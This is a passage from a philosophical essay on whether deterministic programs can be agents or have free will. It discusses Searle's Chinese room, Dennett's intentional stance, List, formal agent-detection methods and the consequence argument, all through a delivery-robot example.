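Bishop replied to Chalmers by asking how something that never happens could affect what a robot experiences. His example is a robot, R<sub>1</sub>, that sees a red square while running a program with branches for different inputs. Since the square stays in view, many branches never run. An engineer deletes these one at a time until the result is R<sub>2</sub>, which can only go through a single fixed sequence. If R<sub>1</sub> experiences red and R<sub>2</sub> doesn't, then deleting code that wasn't running must have changed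 the experience at some point. Bishop finds this implausible. He concludes that if R<sub>1</sub> experiences red, so does R<sub>2</sub>, and so does a rock with the right labels. Anyone who denies that rocks have experiences should therefore deny that running a program is enough to produce them.

Ron Chrisley objected that deleting a branch also removes the test that decides which branch to take, and that test does run. R<sub>1</sub> and R<sub>2</sub> therefore differ in what happens inside them. Bishop replied that a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, may replace a test with a simple jump to save time if it can tell that the test will always have the same result. He thinks it absurd that a robot's experience should depend on which compiler someone used. That may well be absurd, but a functionalist who identifies experiences with detailed patterns of causation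 could accept it, since a compiler that removes the test and one that keeps it produce machines with different causal structures.

In any case, Bishop's argument is about experience, and it doesn't carry over to agency. Suppose an engineer fixes the delivery robot's charge reading at 15 per cent and deletes every branch of code that this reading leaves unused. The robot takes the flat road exactly as before, but it would now also take the flat road with a full battery and a working sensor. Its low charge no longer makes any difference to its route, so the robot has lost the control that it had. The unused code matters because control over one's actions is at least partly a matter of what one can do, and a part can affect what something can do without ever being used, just as a full fire extinguisher that nobody ever uses can still do more than an empty one.

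### The man in the room

In The New York Review of Books, Searle described his wall argument as an extension of his earlier and more famous Chinese room argument. He meant the wall to show that physics doesn't determine what counts as a symbol, and the room to show that symbols don't determine their own meaning. Someone who agrees with Chalmers about rocks therefore still has to address the Chinese room argument.

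In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle imagines that he knows no Chinese and is locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and English rules for matching some symbols with others by their shapes. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to return answers as good as a native speaker's, without understanding a word. Searle argues that he is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, so running a program can't be enough for understanding. He also argues more generally that a program consists of rules for handling symbols according to their form, that minds have states with content, and that form alone doesn't supply content.

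If this is right, it affects agency as well as language. If the 15 in the robot's memory is only a shape that the rules match with other shapes, the robot has no belief about its battery, and without beliefs it isn't an intentional agent, no matter how well it steers.

According to the systems reply, the man is only one component, and if anything understands Chinese, it is the whole system of man, rules and paper. Chalmers argues that there are two causal organisations in the room, one in the man's brain and one among the marks on the paper, and that each could support its own mind. The usual objection is that the man could memorise the rules and apply them in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But on Chalmers's view, the man's brain would then be running a second program, and his own lack of understanding wouldn't settle whether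 that program supported a mind that understood Chinese. This seems enough to block Searle's inference from the man to the system, though it doesn't show that the system understands anything.

Another response, the robot reply, is to give the program a body, so that its symbols can acquire meaning by being connected in the right way to the things they stand for, through cameras, sensors and limbs. The delivery robot already has such connections, since its stored charge estimate goes down as the battery drains and affects where the robot goes to recharge. A defender of Searle can respond by putting the man inside the robot. He receives a slip of paper with a squiggle on it from the battery sensor, looks it up, and passes back another squiggle that turns the wheels, without knowing that he is driving.

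The man in the room doesn't know what the squiggle means, but the robot reply never depended on his knowing. The squiggle still varies with the battery's charge, so the robot reaches the charging point instead of stopping halfway up the hill. Whether that is enough for the squiggle to mean "15 per cent charge" is a hard question about representation. A fuel gauge varies with the fuel in a tank, and most people would say that it indicates the level without believing anything. The robot reply is therefore better at showing what the original room lacks than at showing that adding it would be enough.

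Searle held that a mechanism needs causal powers equal to the brain's to have states with content, and that designing a program doesn't supply them. He never claimed that only brains could have such powers. But a machine running a program does have causal powers, including the power to respond to a low battery by changing course. To deny that the robot has states with content, Searle would have to say which further powers it lacks, and the Chinese room argument doesn't show what they are.

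### Simulated storms and real sums

Searle accepted that a computer could simulate a brain, just as it can simulate the weather. But a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet, and perhaps a computer that simulates deciding, however accurately, doesn't decide anything either.

Some simulations don't fall short of the real thing in this way. If a computer simulates someone adding 7 and 5 and arrives at 12, it has added 7 and 5. When Searle sets out the view he means to criticise, he describes a person and a computer doing long division by the same algorithm, the person consciously and the computer not. He could insist that the computer is dividing only for someone who reads its states as numbers. That would be more persuasive if the numbers only appeared on a screen, but when the robot compares 15 with 17, the result moves the wheels whether or not anyone reads it.

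A storm involves wind and water, which a weather model represents but does not contain. A sum, by contrast, requires only the right relation between some numbers and a result, which a simulation can itself have. Deciding seems to have something in common with each. Settling on a route and planning the rest of the round around it depend on how states relate to one another, like the steps of a sum, but guiding movement also requires something to move.

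Suppose the company tests the planner in a simulated city before sending the robot out. The planner receives a charge reading of 15 per cent and selects the flat road. No parcel moves, so nothing has been delivered, just as no rain falls in a weather model. It is much less clear that the planner made no choice, because it made the same comparison that it would have made on the street. A pilot in a flight simulator really decides to pull up, even though no aircraft climbs. An opponent will say that the pilot's decision is real because the pilot has a brain. But that objection is about brains, and it doesn't depend on whether the surroundings are simulated.

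Once the robot is on a real street, it is making a delivery, not simulating one. Its battery drains, and the parcel arrives late. The comparison with a storm applies only if deciding includes some further physical process that the program merely represents. Metabolism would be one example, since simulated digestion provides no nutrients. Another might be conscious experience, particularly on integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to the physical causal structure of the hardware. Someone who holds such a view has to explain why choosing a route must involve that process; otherwise, the storm comparison only repeats the claim that the material matters.

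## What would make a program an agent and not just a mechanism?

A thermostat's setting is a difference-making cause, just as the delivery robot's low charge is. Anyone who thinks the robot is an agent and the thermostat isn't has to say what separates them, and a functionalist has to do so without appealing to living tissue or experience. Functionalists have mostly tried two approaches. One is to ask whether beliefs and goals explain a system's behaviour better than a description of its workings does. The other is to ask whether the system would behave differently if its actions stopped having their usual effects.

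### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to its parts. From the design stance, we assume it will do what its makers built it to do, as when we set an alarm clock without knowing what is inside. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it probably believes and wants, and expect it to act in whatever way would get it what it wants, given those beliefs.

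A dispatcher who watches a delivery robot on a map takes the intentional stance toward it. She knows where the parcel is going and how much charge is left, so she expects the robot to take the flat road. She doesn't need to know what language its planner is written in, and her prediction would still work if the company replaced the processor and rewrote the code.

Dennett thought this kind of success was all there was to being an agent with beliefs and desires. List quotes a 2009 definition on which anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance is an intentional system. The word "usefully" excludes many things, including falling stones. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses this example, which comes from Dennett. We could say the stone wants to reach the ground, but we would still have to explain why it follows a parabola and not some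 other path, whereas Newtonian physics predicts the parabola directly.

Many people object that the definition seems to make agency depend on how someone chooses to look at a thing. List therefore treats the success of intentional explanations as evidence that a system is an agent, not as what makes it one. Similarly, a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, but it isn't what makes them able to. He also compares agency to gravity, which we believe in because it explains how things move, though we don't think our explanations create it.

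The two versions can lead to different conclusions. Suppose a clerk at the depot is secretly steering the robot by radio. The dispatcher can still predict the robot as well as before, so the robot is an intentional system on a literal reading of Dennett's definition. On List's version, her success is good but misleading evidence that the robot is an agent, since the beliefs and desires are the clerk's. Dennett could reply that she is really predicting a larger system that includes the clerk. That seems right, but it's easier to explain why the larger system is the better candidate if agency depends on something besides her success at predicting.

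List treats the usefulness of attributing beliefs and desires to a system as evidence that it really has them, though he still defines them by what they do. But usefulness alone is weak evidence. Electricians find it useful to think of current as water in a pipe, even though there is no water in the wires. The evidence is stronger when no rival explanation works as well, so its strength depends largely on what the rivals are.

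### Thermostats and chess programs

We can say that a thermostat "believes" the room is at 17 degrees, "wants" it to be at 20, and so turns on the heating. These descriptions perfectly predict what it does. Dennett accepted the thermostat as the simplest artefact towards which one can take the intentional stance, but most people think a criterion for agency is too weak if it counts a thermostat as an agent.

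A chess program is a harder case. It scores each legal move and plays the one with the highest score, which sounds like making a choice. List points out that we can also describe the program without mentioning choice, as a set of possible board configurations and a fixed function that takes each one to the next. He thinks this description explains the program equally well, and he proposes that we should ascribe free will to a system only if viewing it as a choice-making agent is *clearly superior* to the alternatives. Thermostats and chess programs fail this test, but people pass it because in practice we often can't explain what they do in any other way.

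List mentions a possible objection to his treatment of the chess program in a footnote. To specify the function that takes each configuration to the next, we may have to say that it picks the highest-scoring move. If so, the supposedly non-agential description still includes scores and choosing. This is a serious difficulty, because there are far too many chess positions to list the function's values one by one. But describing something as maximising a quantity doesn't make it an agent. Physicists can describe a ray of light as taking the quickest path between two points, though light isn't an agent.

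Whether the delivery robot meets the threshold also depends on how much of its behaviour we consider. A single rule covers its choice at the fork in the road: if it has enough charge for the flat road but not for the hill, it takes the flat road. Talk of beliefs and desires adds nothing. But over a working day the robot might deliver forty parcels, avoid closed streets, and stop twice to charge. A list of rules covering all of this would be very long, while the explanation that the robot is trying to deliver its parcels without running out of charge would still be short.

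The engineers who wrote the planner could still explain every turn from the code. List says that we may ascribe agency to an AI system if it is so complex that non-intentional explanations are practically infeasible, but what is feasible depends partly on who is explaining. It would be strange if the robot stopped being an agent because someone released a better debugging tool, or if people stopped being agents because neuroscientists had learned to predict their movements from their neurons. List can avoid this result because, on his view, better tools would change our evidence about the robot and not the robot itself. His threshold is therefore more plausible as a rule about when we are entitled to call something an agent than as an account of what agents are.

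### Comparing an agent with a device

Orseau and colleagues turned the comparison between explanations into a calculation. They describe a system both as a *device*, which maps its past inputs and outputs to its next output, and as an *agent*, which has a goal and usually takes one of the best available actions for reaching it. Both kinds of description assign a probability to the system's observed behavior.

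The calculation starts by giving "agent" and "device" a probability of one half each. Within each category, it spreads that probability over many particular descriptions. In the most general version, a description that is ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, so each extra bit halves its weight. Bayes' rule then gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M<sub>g</sub> / (M<sub>g</sub> + M<sub>d</sub>),

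where M<sub>g</sub> is the weighted average of the probabilities that the goal descriptions assigned to the behaviour, and M<sub>d</sub> is the same for the device descriptions.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the robot makes 20 moves, each in one of four directions. A lookup table needs 2 bits to record each move, or 40 bits in all, and it fits the behaviour exactly. A goal such as "reach the charging point" takes 10 bits to describe, but it predicts each move with a probability of only 0.9, because the robot sometimes swerves for pedestrians. If these are the only two candidates:

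- The lookup table scores 2<sup>−40</sup> × 1, or about 9.1 × 10<sup>−13</sup>.
- The goal scores 2<sup>−10</sup> × 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 1.2 × 10<sup>−4</sup>.

The table fits better, but the odds still favour the goal by about 130 million to one, because the goal accounts for most of the moves at once while the table must list each one separately.

But a lookup table is an easy mechanical explanation to beat. Suppose the rule "keep the wall on your left" takes 8 bits and also predicts all 20 moves. It scores 2<sup>−8</sup>, and the odds now favour a device over an agent by about 33 to one. A high probability of agency therefore means little unless someone has looked hard for a simple mechanical rule.

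Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device descriptions could take account only of what was directly in front of the triangle and which way it had last moved. The agent descriptions each gave it one of the balloons as a goal and allowed for some mistakes. For these experiments, the researchers used simpler weights in place of description lengths. Converted into odds, their results were:

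| What the triangle did | Favoured description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 250 million to one |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | Device | More than 30 million to one |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 to one |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | Agent | About 98,000 to one |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | Agent | About 700 trillion to one |
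| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to one |

The inefficient route is better evidence of a goal than the direct one, because the balloon was hard to reach and simply reacting to walls would probably not have led there. The triangle that changed course counted as an agent only because the researchers had allowed for changes of goal. Without that allowance, the device description fit its movement better. The method has only two categories, device and agent, and the randomly moving triangle was not much like either.

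The method gives neither description of Dennett's thermostat a clear advantage, because the mechanical one, "if it is too cold, turn on the heating", is about as long as the agent one, "keep the room near 20 degrees". The same reasoning favours describing some programs as agents even though they don't plan at all. Orseau and colleagues mention the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. The network can play well by simply reacting to the current position. A mechanical description of it would consist mostly of a huge list of numerical weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

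One complication is that the robot's own planner is also a mechanical description of the robot, and it contains the goal. Orseau and colleagues note that if computing time is ignored, describing an agent as a device takes at most a fixed number of extra bits, equal to the length of a program that turns goals into behaviour. They suggest penalising descriptions that take a long time to compute. This would count planning time against devices but not against agents, so they also suggest penalising goals more heavily, for instance by counting their length twice. In the illustration above, that would cut the odds in favour of the goal from 130 million to one to about 127,000 to one.

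So the result depends on several choices about how to set up the calculation. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the probability subjective, because it reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge. They also say that every physical system can be described as an agent or as a device. The calculation determines which description is more economical. For Dennett, that comes close to settling whether the system is an agent, but for List it is only evidence.

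### What if the robot's actions had different effects?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that Orseau's approach could mistake a rock for an agent because it relies on actual behaviour. If a rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, its behaviour is ideal for stopping the water. They add that the approach can't work where there is very little behaviour to compress. For example, the robot's single turn at the fork takes one bit to describe, and no goal has a shorter description.

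Kenton and colleagues propose that an agent would change its policy, its rule for choosing actions, if its actions affected the world differently. The rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, but a firm that knew its customers had become more sensitive to price would probably charge a different price. They offer this as a more precise version of Dennett's idea that reasons move agents. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the definition and calls it "functional agency" to make clear that it concerns what a system does, not what it experiences.

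Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it tries to go left, the probability is 0.3. An experimenter can then find out what the mouse is after in four steps:

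1. Move the cheese, so that it is usually on the left, and let the mouse find out. The mouse starts going left.
2. Put the cheese back, but change the ice so that the mouse usually slips the wrong way. The mouse again starts going left, because that is now the best way to end up on the right.
3. Make the mouse's chance of getting cheese independent of where it ends up. The mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.
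4. Make the mouse's choice have no effect on anything. It now stops responding to where the cheese is too, so its earlier responses were due to what its choice could achieve.

Kenton and colleagues prove that such a procedure will correctly identify the decisions and goals in a system, given five assumptions. One is that agents always choose optimally, but mice and people don't always do so. Another is that no two agents share a goal. If a person and a robot assistant want exactly the same thing, the procedure wrongly treats them as one agent. It could make the same mistake about the delivery robot and a dispatcher whose only goal is to get the parcels delivered.

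The thermostat fails this test. If someone replaced the heater with a cooling unit, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold, making the room colder. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooling unit, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They think this shows that simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to whatever made them.

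The result for the delivery robot depends on its software. Suppose the city resurfaces the hill, so that climbing it uses only 8 per cent of the battery. If the planner measures how much charge each road uses and updates its estimates, the robot will start going over the hill. If the figure of 17 per cent is fixed in the code, the robot will keep taking the flat road until an engineer changes the figure. The robot's charge makes a difference to its route in both cases, so both versions have the sort of control that List and Menzies describe, but only the one that updates its estimates responds to the results of its choices.

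A few lines of code could make a thermostat pass part of the test, though. They would reverse its output whenever the room got colder with the unit switched on, so it would adapt to the cooling unit. It's hard to believe that those few lines would turn a mechanism into an agent, but perhaps they would make it slightly more like one. If so, agency depends on how wide a range of changes a system can cope with, and there may be no particular point at which it begins. The robot can adapt to changes in the hill, the traffic and its own battery, and a person can adapt to far more.

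*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) raises a more technical objection. The test relies on separating ordinary variables, such as where the mouse goes, from "mechanism" variables that describe how the ordinary ones depend on each other. Kenton and colleagues don't define what makes something a mechanism variable, and one can write essentially the same causal model with or without mechanism variables. In an example with the same causal structure as the mouse's, their algorithm finds an agent in one version and none in the other. This is a problem for the algorithm more than for the basic idea, since the mouse would respond to the cheese however anyone drew the diagram. But it means the algorithm can't yet settle disputed cases.

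### Does learning from rewards make an agent?

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually learns to favour the actions that earn more of it. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), which the philosopher Patrick Butlin co-wrote, treats this as a plausible route to what it calls robust agency. The field's basic aim is to build agents, and learning from reward is central to how humans and other animals act. Research on planning at several levels of abstraction, from broad aims down to single movements, brings these programs closer to robust agency.

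Kenton and colleagues are more cautious. Most such programs stop learning when training ends, so if the effects of their actions later change, they carry on as before, like the thermostat with the cooling unit. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent but not, in general, the trained program it produces. This sounds odd at first, because the trained program steers the robot through the streets.

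The oddity is smaller if we look at what the program has learned. One robot might learn only a habit of turning left at a certain junction when its charge is low. Another might learn a model of the streets, keep it up to date, and use it to compare the likely results of each turn. If a landslide blocks the left-hand road, the first robot will keep driving up to the rubble, while the second can go another way as soon as its model includes the landslide. Both robots learned from rewards, so that can't explain the difference. It matters more whether the finished system still represents what its actions will lead to.

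### Does agency depend on a frame of reference?

All these tests require someone to decide what counts as the system and what counts as a goal. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that this is unavoidable, because we can't apply any of their four conditions for agency, adapted from Barandiaran and colleagues (2009), without a prior, arbitrary commitment.

- **A boundary.** An agent must be distinct from its surroundings. But Niels Bohr pointed out that a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or as part of the world, depending on what they are doing with it. One could likewise include the robot's battery in the agent or treat it as something the agent has to manage.
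- **Being the source of action.** A bird flaps its own wings, whereas a wall falls because a wrecking ball hits it. Kenton and colleagues themselves say that whether their method finds an agent depends on which variables are in the causal model.
- **A goal.** Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be described as having the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. There is also a mathematical result behind this point. If every outcome is worth zero, then every action is as good as any other, so *any* behaviour is optimal for that goal.
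- **Adaptation.** A fixed rule that responds differently to different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts as adapting. It isn't adaptive if only a change in the rule counts.

Abel and colleagues say that their argument is purely philosophical and that they give neither a formal definition of a frame nor a proof. They seem right that one has to make these decisions, but it is much less clear that the decisions are arbitrary. A passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and high relative to the track, but that doesn't make speed a matter of taste. Some frames are also more useful than others. If we say that the robot aims to deliver its parcels, we can predict what it will do when it meets a closed road, whereas saying that the broken thermostat aims at 20 degrees lets us predict nothing beyond what we already know from its being stuck. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest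 that one might choose frames by their predictive or explanatory power, which would bring us back to Dennett.

Opponents of functionalism can object to an earlier step in the argument. Fourie (2026) explains in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* that the biological account from which Abel and colleagues take their conditions requires a system to mark out its own boundary, without an observer drawing it. Whether that is a good requirement depends on whether an agent has to be alive. In any case, Abel and colleagues' argument applies to people as well as programs, so if it showed that the robot was an agent only relative to a frame, it would show the same about the robot's owner.

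### Degrees and types

Some philosophers respond to these borderline cases by listing several capacities instead of looking for a single dividing line. Chai and Railton's seven capacities are one such list. Leonard Dung's, as Fourie reports it, consists of goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. The delivery robot might score high on goal-directedness and planning but low on autonomy, because the company assigns all its tasks. A chess program would score higher than the robot on planning but lower on efficacy, since it affects little outside the game. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel use autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, mainly because different combinations call for different kinds of oversight. Their list leaves out intentionality, so people can use it to regulate a machine without first agreeing on whether it has beliefs.

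Profiles like these help avoid some pointless arguments between people who agree about everything the robot can do and disagree only about how much of it deserves the word "agent". But profiles can't be used to settle whether one of their dimensions applies at all. A critic who thinks the robot has no real beliefs will give it zero for intentionality, while a functionalist will score it above zero.

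Fourie's own scheme sorts agency by type, not by amount. Agency can be moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight combinations. A company, for example, is uncontroversially a collective, non-human legal agent, because it can sign contracts and be sued. Whether an AI system could be an *individual* non-human legal agent is much more controversial. Fourie's distinction is useful because something can take actions with legal consequences without meeting the high standards for moral agency. So a law that recognised the delivery robot as a legal agent would be little evidence that the robot had goals of its own, since legislators could pass it simply to make insurance easier.

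### What is up to the robot?

Maud van Lier thinks we need a dividing line between agents and mere causes. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders once defined an agent as a system that starts a change in its environment, and they accepted that a human being and an earthquake do not differ on this point. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, van Lier (2023) objects that "agent" then means no more than "cause" or "force". She calls a thing an agent only if something can be *up to* it.

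Her hard case is the self-driving laboratory, where an AI system forms hypotheses, designs experiments and has a robotic platform carry them out. It is impressively independent compared with ordinary automation, but its method is largely predetermined and its field narrow compared with a scientist's. One could say that engineers have merely automated more of the work. She leaves open whether the laboratory is an agent, but thinks a narrower concept of agency at least leads us to ask the question.

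van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, develop this into a threshold. It is up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but not whether it sheds hair. What is up to an agent depends on three things that keep affecting one another: what it has learned and done so far, the range of ways in which it can act, and its environment. An agent also develops new goals while pursuing the ones it started with. A capuchin monkey that learns to crack open food with a stone may go on to try cracking open all sorts of other objects. Because each agent has its own history, we can anticipate roughly what an agent of a certain kind will do, but never exactly.

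The account was designed so that an artificial system could meet it, and it requires neither life nor consciousness. By its standards, two new delivery robots of the same model differ only in their serial numbers. After a year on different streets, one may have learned from its own experience to avoid a certain hill on frosty mornings. Learning from experience is not a very demanding requirement, since a spam filter also adapts to its user's mail. The requirement of new goals rules out more simple programs. The robot would meet it only if it came to pursue something beyond its deliveries and the steps needed to make them.

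van Lier and Muñoz-Gil defend having a threshold, against John Symons and Syed Abumusab, who prefer to study agency in dimensions and degrees. They argue that we treat agents differently from things that merely have some agent-like qualities. We rely on machines, for instance, but we trust people. That is a good practical reason for drawing a line somewhere, but it doesn't show that nature has already drawn one. The law treats people differently from their eighteenth birthday, although nobody matures overnight.

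A deeper difficulty is that "up to" is close to the idea we wanted to explain. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil say what influences the things that are up to an agent, but deliberately don't say how anything comes to be up to it. They take the phrase from Helen Steward, who argues that nothing could be up to any agent, even a fairly simple animal, if earlier events had already settled everything that happens. They sympathize with her view but don't endorse it. If she is right, a robot whose sensor readings and stored values fix every turn is not an agent of any kind, even if its goals explain its behavior well.

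## Could a deterministic program have done otherwise?

Steward's worry applies to every kind of agency, but most philosophers who think determinism rules out free will make a weaker claim. They can allow that the delivery robot is an agent but deny that it has free will, because it could never have taken the other road. List's account of free will has room for this objection, since he thinks that, give or take some fine-tuning, something has free will if and only if it has intentional agency, alternative possibilities and causal control.

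A functionalist can argue that the robot meets the first condition, and its low charge does affect where it goes. It is harder to see what alternatives it could have, since the same sensor readings and stored values always lead to the same route.

### The consequence argument

In the 1970s and 1980s, Peter van Inwagen developed what is probably the best-known argument that free will and determinism are incompatible. If determinism is true, everything we do is a consequence of the laws of nature and the state of the world long before we were born. We have no choice about the laws or the distant past, so we have no choice about their consequences, including our own actions.

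The same reasoning applies to the robot:

1. The robot's code, stored values and sensor readings together settle that it turns left.
2. The robot has no choice about its code.
3. The robot has no choice about the values and readings it already has.
4. So the robot has no choice about turning left.

One objection to the third premise is that the robot's earlier decisions affected its present state. For example, it would have more charge now if it hadn't made a detour this morning. But the argument applies equally to the detour and to every earlier decision since someone switched the robot on. It also applies to a robot that learns, because such a robot changes some of its own stored values by a rule it didn't choose.

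The argument doesn't require the universe to be deterministic. Even if the traffic depended on chance, the robot would still have no choice about its route if its program allowed only one response to each traffic condition.

Compatibilists have often replied by denying that the past or the laws are fixed in the sense the argument needs. They could say that if the robot had turned right, its stored values would already have been slightly different, though turning right would not have caused the difference. *No Easy Compatibilism* reports that many philosophers find such replies hard to accept, because it's so plausible that the past and the laws are fixed. Other compatibilists examine what it means to say that something "could have" happened.

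### "I can, but I won't"

The computer scientist John McCarthy (2000), one of the founders of artificial intelligence, wanted to know what kinds of free will would make robots more useful, and made no attempt to console people who find determinism distressing. He wrote the options open to an agent P in a situation s as

Poss(P, s) = {x | Can(P, x, s)},

which is the set of all results x that P can bring about in s.

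McCarthy defines "can" by treating the world as a number of machines that send one another signals. To find out what one machine can do, we imagine disconnecting its outgoing wires and sending signals down them ourselves. If some sequence of signals would eventually produce a result, the machine can bring about that result, even if it would actually have sent different signals.

McCarthy illustrates this with three small machines. One is a counter that starts at 0 and, at each step, adds the number it receives from machine A and twice the number it receives from machine B. On the first step, A will send 2 and B will send 0, so the counter will jump to 2. Since it never goes down, it will never show 1. But A *can* make it show 1, because the counter would show 1 if A sent 1 on the first step. B can't, because A's 2 will arrive whatever B sends. All three machines are deterministic, yet A and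 B clearly differ in what they can do. He sums up A's position with "I can, but I won't", a remark he credits to four-year-old Sarah McCarthy.

We can do the same with the robot by imagining that we send commands to its motors ourselves. At 15 per cent charge, it can start up the hill, because some commands would make it do so, but if its estimates are right, it can't get over the hill to the charging point, because no commands would get it that far. Neither answer depends on whether the planner is deterministic.

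This notion of "can" is useful to a program that decides by reasoning. Until the program finishes reasoning, it hasn't worked out what it will do, so it has to treat everything its outputs could achieve as available. A route planner, for example, could never compare two routes if it had to leave out every route it was going to reject.

What an agent can do also depends on where we disconnect it. If we took over a person's joints, McCarthy says, we would conclude that they could jump over a building. If we took over the nerve signals to their muscles, we would no longer conclude that, but we would still say they could ride a unicycle without having learned. Similarly, if we controlled the robot's motor commands, we would say it can go to an address that isn't in its memory, but not if we could change only which stored destination its planner selected. McCarthy thinks there is no single best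 notion of "can", and that we use different ones for different purposes.

His definition is too generous to show that the robot has free will, because it depends on an agent's position in the world and not on what happens inside the agent. If someone replaced the planner with a device that always sent the command for "left", the robot would still count as able to turn right. List (2012), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, makes a related objection to the view that people can do otherwise as long as they would succeed if they tried. The objection is that someone with a deep obsession might be unable to try.

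McCarthy has a partial answer, because he thinks free will comes in degrees and depends on more than having options. He ascribes none to a car and "a minimal kind" to a chess program, because the program considers alternatives, which the device that only ever sends "left" does not do. People have more free will than chess programs, partly because they can think about their options as a set. A chess player may notice that a position is cramped and try to avoid such positions in future. The robot would do something similar if it noticed that its low charge had left it few routes and set out with more charge the next day.

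This makes McCarthy's account more plausible, but Poss is now only part of it. The rest is how the program chooses among the members of the set, and an incompatibilist will point out that this process could have had only one result.

### Playing the same game twice

Taylor and Dennett (2010), in *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism?*, discuss J. L. Austin's example of a golfer who misses a short putt and says that he could have holed it. They think the claim is true if he holes the putt in at least one of a range of possible situations that are very similar to the actual one. If the range were too wide, it would be true that even a hopeless golfer could have holed the putt, because he does so in a situation where he has had years of lessons. But they see no good reason to restrict the range to situations identical to the actual one until the moment he hits the ball.

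They also compare a deterministic universe to a computer that plays a long series of chess games. In a passage quoted in Information Philosopher's *Who's Afraid of Indeterminism?*, they observe that an ordinary random-number generator will produce the same numbers each time the computer restarts. The whole series of games will therefore be the same even if the program uses one.

Suppose a chess program loses its twelfth game because it doesn't castle. If we restart the computer and wait for the twelfth game, the program will again fail to castle, so the replay doesn't show what it is capable of. We learn more from many similar games, in which an unimportant pawn is on a different square or the pseudorandom number generator has produced a different number. If the program castles in a good number of these, it makes sense to say that it could have castled in the twelfth game. If its programmer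 forgot to include castling, it will never castle, and it couldn't have done so in that game either. This difference between the two programs is real, even though both would fail to castle every time the twelfth game was replayed.

An incompatibilist can accept all of this and still be dissatisfied, because the question was whether this robot could have gone over the hill in the state it was in, not whether a slightly different robot, or the same robot in a slightly different state, would have. Austin himself insisted that he was talking about conditions "as they precisely were". But we don't normally decide what things can do that way. On Dennett's view, as Steward (2006) explains it in *Determinism and Inevitability*, anyone who insisted on holding conditions fixed would have to say that a steamship travelling at 20 knots can't do 25, since under those exact conditions it is doing 20.

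Steward is more critical of Dennett's argument about the Game of Life, a deterministic program in which cells on a grid turn on or off depending on how many of their eight neighbours are on. Some patterns move across the grid, and some, when hit by another pattern, can destroy it and then repair themselves. Dennett argued that such patterns avoid harm, and that since what they avoid must be avoidable, not everything in a deterministic world is inevitable. Steward replies that incompatibilists only claimed that what *actually happens* is inevitable, and the harms that the patterns avoid don't happen. In the same way, if the robot swerves around a pedestrian, we can say that it avoided a collision, but this doesn't show that it could have failed to swerve.

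One could answer that the collision happens in some very similar situations. Steward points out that this uses "could" in a different sense from the definition of determinism, which considers only situations identical to the actual one. The two claims are therefore consistent, but a critic may still think that free will requires the stricter kind of possibility. Taylor and Dennett also claim that the consequence argument relies on an invalid rule of inference. Gustafsson (2020), in *Dennett and Taylor’s alleged refutation of the Consequence Argument*, replies that their objection fails against a better and more standard version of the argument. If he is right, they can't dismiss the argument as a mistake in logic, and their case depends largely on whether their sense of "could" is the one relevant to free will.

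### Four ways to be at the junction

List agrees that we shouldn't require identical situations, but he finds Taylor and Dennett's choice of similar ones somewhat ad hoc. He thinks we can use a theory of agency to decide which situations to include. He argues that determinism is about what is *physically* possible, whereas free will requires that more than one action is possible *for the agent*. The incompatibilist needs a further assumption to connect physical possibility to possibility for the agent, and List thinks that assumption is false.

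Suppose the robot arrives at the junction with 18 per cent of its battery, which is just enough for the hill. The flat road is safer but has roadworks. The planner will choose the flat road unless it expects the roadworks to cost more than 41.5 seconds. The robot's higher-level state is that it is at the junction, wants to deliver its parcel, has just enough charge for either road, and expects a delay of about forty seconds on the flat one. To keep the example small, suppose that only four microstates, or exact states of the machine, fit this description:

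| Microstate | Stored delay | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2 seconds | Turns left, on to the flat road |
| 2 | 41.4 seconds | Turns left, on to the flat road |
| 3 | 41.6 seconds | Turns right, up the hill |
| 4 | 41.8 seconds | Turns right, up the hill |

The robot has only one possible future given microstate 1, but it has two given only its higher-level state, because that state is compatible with all four rows.

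List makes this precise by considering whole histories. Let h be a complete history of the world in microscopic detail, and let h<sub>t</sub> be the part of it up to time t. The world is deterministic if, for any two possible histories h and h′ and any time t,

if h<sub>t</sub> = h′<sub>t</sub>, then h = h′.

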